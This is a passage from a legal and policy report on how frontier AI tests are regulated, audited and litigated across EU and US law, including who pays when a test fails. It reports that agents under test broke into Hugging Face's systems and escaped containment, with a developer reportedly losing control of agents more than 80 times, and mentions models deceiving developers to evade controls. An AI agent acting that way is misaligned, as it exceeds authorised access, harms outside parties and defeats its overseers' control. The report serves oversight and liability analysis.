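| California SB 53 | As in Illinois | The developer; outsiders are optional | Nothing | $1 million per violation, for the developer | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None; they cover auditors | Designated organisations (optional) and registered auditors | Annual reports (SB 813); registration details (AB 1405) | Loss of designation or registration | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

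EU law covers more developers than the three state laws do. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that sold a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to evaluate it under EU law, but the state laws would not apply. Illinois and New York do give some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, to developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. However, the main penalty clauses in both states name only large developers, so a smaller one could apparently ignore these duties without being fined.

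### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out two procedures for high-risk systems. Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it designed the system as documented. Under the other, a notified body examines the management system and the documentation, and issues a certificate if they meet the requirements. Most providers of listed uses follow internal control, but some biometric systems need a notified body.

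In both cases, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance by signing a declaration of conformity (Article 47). The certificate helps the provider show that it followed the procedure, but a regulator can still act against the provider if the system breaks the rules.

Providers normally choose their own notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs third-party assessment, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

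Notified bodies answer to regulators as well as to their customers. Article 45 requires them to tell the authority that designated them which certificates they have issued, refused, suspended or withdrawn. They face fines under Article 99 for breaking the independence rules in Article 31 and most of the subcontracting rules in Article 33. But Article 99 does not list the paragraph of Article 33 that makes a notified body fully responsible for its subcontractors' work. To punish a notified body for a subcontractor's careless testing, an authority would have to use another provision, such as the competence requirements, or restrict the body's designation.

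A provider can also be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover if it gives a notified body or an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This rule protects the assessment as well as the regulator, because assessors depend on what the provider tells them.

Providers do not have to follow these procedures yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to the dates in the table, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

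### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of frontier models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The article allows developers to do all the testing themselves.

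The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models in addition to their own tests. A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. After a failed search, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, developers could rely on the failed-search exception often.

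To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the type of risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. No accreditation scheme covers this work, so the developer is the first to judge who is qualified. It is also the first to judge whether its model is similar enough to an earlier one to need no outside evaluation. The AI Office can question both decisions, but it would usually rely on documents the developer wrote.

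The Code gives evaluators some protection. Signatories agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission, which partly addresses the fear that developers will train on secret questions. They also agree not to sue independent evaluators who study a model after its release, as long as they meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The American state laws give evaluators no comparable protection.

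Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the developer's information is insufficient. It can appoint experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined for the refusal alone. In the laws on frontier models, these experts are the only outside testers the developer does not choose. They must be independent of every AI provider, which might exclude a firm that earns much of its income from testing for developers.

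### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). OpenAI had endorsed the bill (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. In its safety framework, a developer must describe how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents, among other things.

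A developer could therefore pass the audit with a poor test. If it promised in its framework to run 100 easy hacking exercises and ran them all, an auditor could truthfully report that it had kept to the framework. A good auditor might still criticise the exercises when assessing internal controls, but the audit is better suited to catching a developer that skipped a test than one that designed a test badly.

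The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor can therefore bring in specialists, but the Act has no rule on subcontracting. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. The report must list everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it, which makes that person answerable for the whole report, although readers may not learn which specialist did which part.

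The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But it may restrict note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to defend its conclusions if someone challenged them later.

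The auditor gives its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify what it removes. When officials request access to the report, the developer may make the same redactions. The auditor has no duty to make sure that the state sees what it reported, even if a finding is alarming.

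The Act amends the Illinois whistleblower law to bar employers from retaliating against employees who disclose a violation of the Act in good faith. This would give some protection to an audit firm's staff as well as a developer's.

The state can fine a developer for failing to have an audit, but the Act contains no penalty for an auditor that does a careless one. Only the attorney general can seek the fines.

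### Disclosure in New York and California

New York and California do not require an audit. Both states do require large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, to summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois requires the same disclosure. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

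These frameworks can still make outside testing compulsory for some companies. All three states penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a developer that promises outside tests for every new model must have those tests done. A cautious lawyer might advise promising less. New York's law makes that somewhat harder because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer uses third parties. The Illinois law leaves out the words "in detail".

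Hiring an outsider can still help a developer defend itself. New York and Illinois forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If an evaluator's faulty answer key produced a reassuring score, the developer would have a good case for having published it if it had checked the evaluator's competence and methods, and a weaker case if it had never asked who wrote the key. The New York State Senate also preserved a large developer's right to argue that someone else, such as its evaluator, was responsible for an alleged harm.

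The current text of New York's RAISE Act repealed and replaced the version passed in 2025, so older summaries are unreliable. Enforcement now begins in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the delay gives developers more time to prepare. The office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the law may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

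California's attorney general enforces SB 53, according to the California Legislature's summary. The New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, but SB 53 does not expressly bar them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. SB 53 does let certain employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

Most of the test failures of 2026 would probably have escaped the incident-reporting rules in Illinois and New York. Developers there must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition mainly covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and none of the disclosed break-ins caused harm near that scale. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get round its controls and this shows a materially increased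 catastrophic risk, so one could perhaps argue that the rules cover what OpenAI's agents did. Neither law requires evaluators to report incidents. The laws also don't count giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation as deploying it, so a developer can do this before publishing anything about the model.

### California's rules for auditors

From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably qualify. A test of whether a model can break into a network measures the model and not the company's controls, so an evaluator that only runs such tests may never need to register.

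Registered auditors must state the limits of each audit, including any evidence they could not get, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not audit work that they materially designed, developed or operated for the same company, so in covered audits they cannot assess a test that they materially helped to design.

An auditor also may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The rule on moving from auditor to developer is weaker. The enacted text forbids a person from seeking or accepting a job with the developer only while working on the audit, so they may apply as soon as that work ends. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it.

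Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards. If they commit violations, the state notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The state can remove other auditors from the register for violations, after giving them notice and a chance to correct the problem, and can refer them to the attorney general.

SB 813 adds an optional designation for expert auditors. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The text on GovBuddy directs the state to decide how to suspend or remove an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or cybersecurity lapses. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence.

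Developers gain only limited legal protection from such an audit. If somebody sues over harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law leaves the work to an existing agency instead.

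Neither California law has a specific rule on subcontracting. AB 1405 forbids an unregistered person from conducting a covered audit, but does not specify whether a biologist who performs one part of the audit counts as conducting it. The agency can settle this by regulation. Until it does, a lead auditor would be safest using registered firms for any part that could count as an audit by itself.

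### The White House accord and the prospect of federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
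2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they identify.

The accord comes closer than the Illinois audit to addressing what went wrong in 2026, because its external assessor examines whether safeguards work. An assessor reviewing OpenAI's controls in June would have had reason to ask what happened after an alert. But the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The companies are to develop standards themselves at regular meetings.

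A court could not enforce the accord against a company that simply failed to hire an outside assessor. But if the company falsely claimed that an outside assessor had assessed its catastrophic-risk controls, the attorney general of Illinois or New York could treat the claim as a false statement under state law once those states' laws take effect.

There is little public evidence so far of how the companies are carrying it out. Anthropic's October agreement with METR appears to fit the third layer, at least for the risks METR examines. In November, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) advised company boards on more active oversight. It was written for EY, which sells audits and would benefit if boards bought more.

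Congress could change the legal position much more than the accord has. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Developers would still hire the auditors, but licensing would give the government a way to remove a bad auditor. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to set up a system of independent verification organisations.

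As of early November 2026, no federal statute appears to have displaced the state laws. The president opposes them, but overriding them would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. In July, Crowell & Moring wrote that federal legislation was unlikely in the near term and that the three states had in effect created a national standard. Illinois has prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply with a designated federal regime instead of its own, provided the federal rules require audits that are at least as strict.

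### One developer under several regimes

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and sells its models in the EU, Illinois, New York and California. It has signed the Code of Practice and the White House accord. In February 2028 it hires an independent firm for the Illinois audit, and the firm finishes in April. In June it releases a much more capable model, and it also sells a biometric identification system built on that model.

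| Duty or commitment | Could the April audit meet it? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audit | Yes | Publication of the summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| White House accord, external assessment | Yes, if the firm also tests whether the safeguards work | A report to the board committee |
| New York and California disclosures | No, but the developer can cite the audit | Its own framework, and a report on the June model that states the role of outside evaluators |
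| Weight in a California lawsuit over harm | Only if the audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 | Agreement on that standard before the audit begins |
| EU model evaluation (Article 55) | No, because it checked compliance and not the new model | Tests of the June model |
| Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice | No | Qualified evaluators for the June model, unless an exception applies |
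| Evaluation by the Commission (Article 92) | No | Access for the Commission and any experts it appoints |
| EU assessment of the biometric system | No | A notified body, or internal control if the developer fully applied the relevant standards |
| Incident reports | No | A separate process that can meet deadlines of 72 hours or less |

The developer could get more from the audit by widening its scope. It could ask the firm to check the safeguards for the accord while examining internal controls for Illinois, because much of the evidence would be the same. It could also ask for findings in a form its staff could reuse in the New York and California disclosures.

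The developer needs at least two organisations, one to test the June model for the Code of Practice and another to audit the company. If one firm did both, then at the next Illinois audit it might have to assess how well the developer used outside evaluators, and so judge its own test. From 2029, AB 1405 would forbid a firm from doing this in a covered audit.

The firm and the developer would also have to agree on which documents the firm may keep. Illinois allows the developer to forbid copying and retention, but from 2029 California will require a registered auditor to keep the documents behind its findings for ten years. They could agree that the firm stores its own working papers securely and the developer preserves the originals, but they would need to confirm that California accepts this.

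If the developer neglected all of these duties, the EU could impose by far the largest fine, up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million. Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first violation. A lawyer with a limited budget might therefore start with the EU model evaluation, even though Illinois is the only one of these jurisdictions that requires the developer to hire an auditor for its frontier work.

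## Who pays when a test is wrong or causes harm

Fines go to the state, so people who suffer a loss usually have to sue for compensation. A faulty AI safety test can contribute to a loss by producing a reassuring score, after which the developer releases a model that helps someone do harm. A test can also cause damage directly, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who pays in either situation, so lawyers have to reason from older cases, including ones about fire extinguishers, company accounts and breast implants.

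### The developer's liability for a dangerous release

In the invented biology test, the best estimate of the true score was 56.5 per cent, but the laboratory could have reported 44 per cent, which is below the developer's 50 per cent threshold for adding safeguards. Suppose the developer then released the model without the safeguards, and a criminal used it to grow a virus that made people ill. A patient who sued the developer for negligence would have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the illness.

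The developer could defend itself by showing that it had hired a competent laboratory and questioned its results. But the developer's own threshold would help the patient prove causation, because it shows what the developer would have done with a correct score. A civil court normally asks only what is more likely than not, so an estimate of 56.5 per cent might be enough despite its margin of error. The patient would still have to show that the safeguards would have stopped this particular criminal, which could be much harder.

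The law is also unclear on how carefully a developer has to test. Robinson (2026), writing about the 2026 incidents, notes that precautions such as restricting network access are recognised good practice but not yet a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. A developer might argue that it tested as carefully as its competitors did. American courts consider industry practice but don't treat it as conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios and missed the weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

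In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts include negligence and strict liability. Florida also alleges that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for only one week and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The case is pending, and no court has tested these allegations. If Florida proved them, OpenAI would have no outside evaluator to blame for the short test.

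Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead, but that decision did not settle the question for other courts.

### The new EU product liability rules

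EU law will soon be clearer. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault and brings AI and other software within its scope, according to Inside Privacy. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three countries had finished with less than four months to go:

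| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

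Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn, so the first row may now include more countries. Northern Ireland also has to implement the Directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. They have to rely on the older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible.

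Under the Directive, a patient in the virus example would have to prove that the model was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording, which could make these presumptions easier to obtain.

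Under the development risk defence, a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The defence should fail in the biology case, because a second look at the answers would have revealed the defect that the test missed. It would have a better chance if several strong evaluators had tried and failed to draw out the ability. Finland plans to keep its long-standing exclusion of the defence, so a developer could be liable there even for an undiscoverable defect.

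Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, so Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. The Directive also applies only to products that someone has placed on the market or put into service, which would normally exclude a research model that escapes from a test.

The Directive's list of liable businesses includes manufacturers, component makers, importers and, in some circumstances, distributors and online platforms, but not evaluators. An evaluator could become liable as a component maker if it also supplied software, such as a safety filter, that the developer built into the product. Otherwise a victim would have to sue the evaluator under national negligence law.

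The AI Liability Directive would have made such negligence claims easier by giving victims access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 after governments and Parliament failed to agree. A victim who wants to sue an evaluator therefore still has to rely on fault-based liability law, which varies across the 27 member states, without the help that the new product rules give against developers.

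### When a tester owes a duty to strangers

An evaluator has a contract with the developer but none with the people a dangerous model might hurt. American law has a rule for this situation, section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law. It applies to someone who provides a service to another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If they do the work carelessly, they can be liable for resulting physical harm in any of three situations:

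- The carelessness increased the risk.
- They had taken over a duty that their customer owed to the third party.
- The harm occurred because the customer or the third party relied on the work.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware applied this principle to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that had approved the design of a fire extinguisher. The extinguisher later exploded and injured people. The court let their claim proceed without finding that the laboratory had been careless. A tester can therefore owe a duty to strangers even if it neither made nor sold the product.

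In the virus example, reliance would be the patient's best argument, since the developer left out the safeguards because it believed the 44 per cent score. Showing that the laboratory had increased the risk would be harder, since the developer might have released the model without any test. The laboratory could also reply that it had promised only to measure a score and had not taken over the developer's duty to release a safe model. The report's wording would affect the reliance argument, because "the model scored 44 per cent on these 200 questions" gives the developer less to rely on than "the model is safe to release".

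The *Hempstead* principle may not carry over easily to the virus example, because that example depends on a criminal misusing the model, whereas the extinguisher injured people without anyone misusing it. A court could decide that the crime broke the chain of causation between the faulty test and the illness. The patient could answer that the test was meant to find out whether the model would help such a criminal, so the crime was the harm a careful test should have helped prevent.

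Courts protect testers much more when strangers lose only money. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of a company that was in fact insolvent, and a lender relied on it. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for ordinary negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that such liability would expose auditors to unlimited claims from people they had never heard of. But the court allowed a fraud claim to go to trial, because an auditor who vouches for something it has no real grounds to believe may be committing fraud.

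The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, a company whose audited accounts overstated its profits, and then took it over. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because audited accounts were meant to help shareholders as a group supervise the company and Caparo had used them for a different purpose.

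These cases would probably protect an AI evaluator from a claim by an investor who bought the developer's shares after reading a favourable report. They would give less protection against a claim by a patient. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. But the same worry about unlimited claims would arise if a model helped to start an epidemic, because an evaluator cannot put a limit on how many people might catch a virus, whereas an aircraft inspector can roughly estimate how many people an aircraft might injure.

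### What the breast-implant cases add

When a manufacturer deceives its certifier and then runs out of money, people harmed by the product may sue the certifier. PIP, a French company, secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, and many of the women with its implants sued TÜV Rheinland, which could still pay.

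Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, a notified body. In case C-219/15, decided in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all the steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to determine when they must pay compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence.

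French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, but the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent in 2021. The judges were particularly concerned with PIP's purchasing records, where a check could have revealed that PIP had bought too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was producing.

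The European ruling would be easiest to apply to a notified body that certifies a high-risk AI system, because the AI Act gives it a similar role. It doesn't apply directly to a company such as Irregular, which tests frontier models under a contract, but such a company can also come across warning signs. If an evaluator had billing records showing five runs of a hacking test, and the developer had supplied the logs of only one, a court might well ask why the evaluator hadn't pursued the other four. Having been deceived would be a weaker excuse because the evaluator already had the evidence.

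An evaluator with little access has a better defence than TÜV Rheinland did, because TÜV Rheinland had a statutory role and rights to inspect PIP that a private evaluator may lack. This gives a cautious evaluator a bad reason to prefer limited access. The evaluator can reduce that temptation by asking for the records it needs and reporting what the developer refused to provide.

### When the test damages an outsider

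A developer can authorise an evaluator to attack its own simulated network, but not anyone else's computer. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. If a person had knowingly broken into its systems in the same way, it would have been a crime. But computer-misuse laws generally depend on what the accused knew or intended, and nobody appears to have told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

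The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both prosecutions and civil claims by victims. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) concentrates on the provision against intentionally accessing a computer without permission and recklessly causing damage. It argues that disabling a model's safeguards while leaving the test connected to an outside network could be reckless. This argument has a gap, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access itself must be intentional.

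The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't quite match OpenAI's. In one, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988 and crashed many of them. Morris had not meant to do damage, but he had designed the program to enter other people's machines. In the other, Porsche deliberately sent a software update to a customer's car. Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* how OpenAI's case differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. The most important difference is probably that Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents inside the test environment.

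Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts such cases by how hard it is to prove a crime. Proof is easiest when someone tells an agent to hack a stranger. If the task was vague, a court might ask whether an unauthorised break-in was foreseeable. Proof is hardest when the agent does something nobody anticipated. But this applies only if there were no earlier warnings, and a court can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it.

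A prosecutor might therefore use the alert of 27 June to argue that OpenAI knew by July that its agents were misbehaving and kept testing anyway. OpenAI could reply that its staff investigated the alert and misjudged it, which is different from choosing not to investigate. UK AISI's case is closer to the vague task, since the institute gave the models internet access but did not explain what they were allowed to do with it.

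Courts are unlikely to treat an agent as a separate legal person who takes the blame. In Amazon's case against Perplexity over its AI browser, a federal judge applied existing computer-access law to the agent's visits to customers' accounts. She granted a preliminary injunction, in large part because Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. The order is on hold while Perplexity appeals. The case also differs from the 2026 tests, because Perplexity built its browser to visit sites such as Amazon's, while the models in those tests attacked targets that their operators had not chosen.

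British law may be more lenient toward an operator that did not intend a break-in. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It is unclear whether or when releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly would be an offence.

No authority appears to have announced a prosecution over the 2026 tests, although a June 2026 executive order directs the US attorney general to prioritise computer-crime cases involving AI. Clyde & Co wrote in *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) that it was too early to tell whether anyone had broken the law or who was responsible.

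### Negligence and independent contractors

A victim that sues for negligence does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. It also does not need section 324A to sue an evaluator that runs a hacking test on its own machines, because the evaluator creates the danger itself. The type of loss is a harder problem, because a hacked company mostly spends money on investigating and repairing its systems, and many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A CFAA claim can cover these costs, but the victim would then have to prove intent. It could therefore find either claim difficult to win.

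Some of the victims would also have trouble gathering evidence because they had not noticed the attacks. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that in these incidents the party that caused the harm also holds the main record of what happened. A developer or evaluator in the United States may have to preserve its test logs if a lawsuit is reasonably likely. Robinson explains that courts can impose serious penalties on a party that destroys such logs to keep them from an opponent.

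Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and the names of the people who approved each decision to reduce safeguards. They say such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It will help only if the company acted on the risks it recorded.

When an evaluator makes the mistake, the victim may want to sue the developer as well, because the developer usually has more money. Under the general American rule, a company that hires an independent contractor isn't liable for the contractor's negligence. But the company can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the contractor, or for a part of the work it controlled. It may also be liable if the work is inherently dangerous, even if it chose the contractor carefully.

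The Irregular incidents show how these exceptions might apply to Anthropic. Irregular built the environments, which suggests that Irregular is liable. But a victim could argue that Anthropic controlled the prompt, which wrongly ruled out internet access, and that Anthropic was itself careless. The victim could also argue that running a skilled hacking model with reduced safeguards is inherently dangerous, a question no court seems to have decided.

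Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it would apply to an evaluator as well as a developer. The victim still has to prove every other part of the claim, and a developer can argue that the evaluator was more at fault.

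It can also be harder to recover damages from a government tester than from a private one. For example, people can sue the US government for ordinary negligence, but generally not over decisions that involve policy judgement. A decision about how much internet access a model needs in a national-security test might be one of these.

### The lawsuits so far

Besides Florida's, three lawsuits in California bear directly on AI developers' tests:

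| Who sued, and when | Defendants | Legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Computer-crime and unfair competition laws | A ruling under unfair competition law, which gives private claimants no damages |
| Four non-profit groups, November 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition law | An injunction |
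| California's attorney general, 16 November 2026 | OpenAI and up to 100 unnamed parties | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | An injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits |

Hugging Face is not involved in LASST's suit, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it spent responding to the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If a court finds LASST's loss too indirect, it could dismiss the suit without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law.

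The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these were incidents OpenAI had reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it can prove.

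An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and would continue to work with the attorney general. If OpenAI argues in court that every major lab had identified the same challenge, the *T.J. Hooper* ruling suggests that this argument will not be enough by itself.

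Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). If a court agreed, an outside approver could in effect block a new model. It would be much closer to a certifier like TÜV Rheinland than to an evaluator that only reports a score, and victims would probably sue it if it approved a dangerous model.

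No evaluator is a defendant in any of these lawsuits, though California could still add parties to its case. The plaintiffs in the California suits seek court orders, penalties or profits rather than damages for the organisations whose systems the models entered. Even if OpenAI lost all three cases, Hugging Face might still have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

### Splitting a $10 million loss

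Several parties may share the blame for a loss, and one of them may be unable to pay its full share. Suppose a faulty test leads to a loss of $10 million. A court decides that the developer was 50 per cent at fault, the evaluator 40 per cent and its subcontractor 10 per cent. The evaluator can pay only $1 million, including any insurance.

Under separate liability, each party owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and whoever pays too much can try to recover the excess from the others. If the subcontractor pays only its own share, the result is as follows:

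| | Share of the fault | Pays under separate liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $5 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Evaluator | $4 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Subcontractor | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Victim recovers** | | **$7 million** | **$10 million** |

The evaluator cannot pay $3 million of its share. The victim bears that loss under separate liability, while the developer bears it under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability therefore gives the developer a much stronger reason to check that its evaluator is competent and insured.

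Joint and several liability can be hard on a small subcontractor. If the developer were insolvent too, the victim could claim everything the others had failed to pay from the subcontractor, although it was only 10 per cent at fault. Some American states reduce this risk by dividing an unpaid share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Under that rule, a solvent developer would pay $7.5 million and the subcontractor $1.5 million.

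How much a victim can claim from each defendant depends on where they sue and sometimes on the type of loss. In California personal injury cases, each defendant can generally be made to pay all of the financial losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If $6 million of the loss were financial and $4 million were for pain and suffering, the victim could recover at most $9.4 million. The EU's new Directive makes liable businesses jointly responsible, but an evaluator normally isn't one of them, so the victim would claim the whole amount from the developer. The developer could then try to recover part of it from the evaluator under national law or their contract.

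### Protecting evaluators without leaving victims unpaid

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. For AI evaluators, it can mean protection from lawsuits by the developer and criminal prosecution, or protection from claims by victims, and the two have very different consequences.

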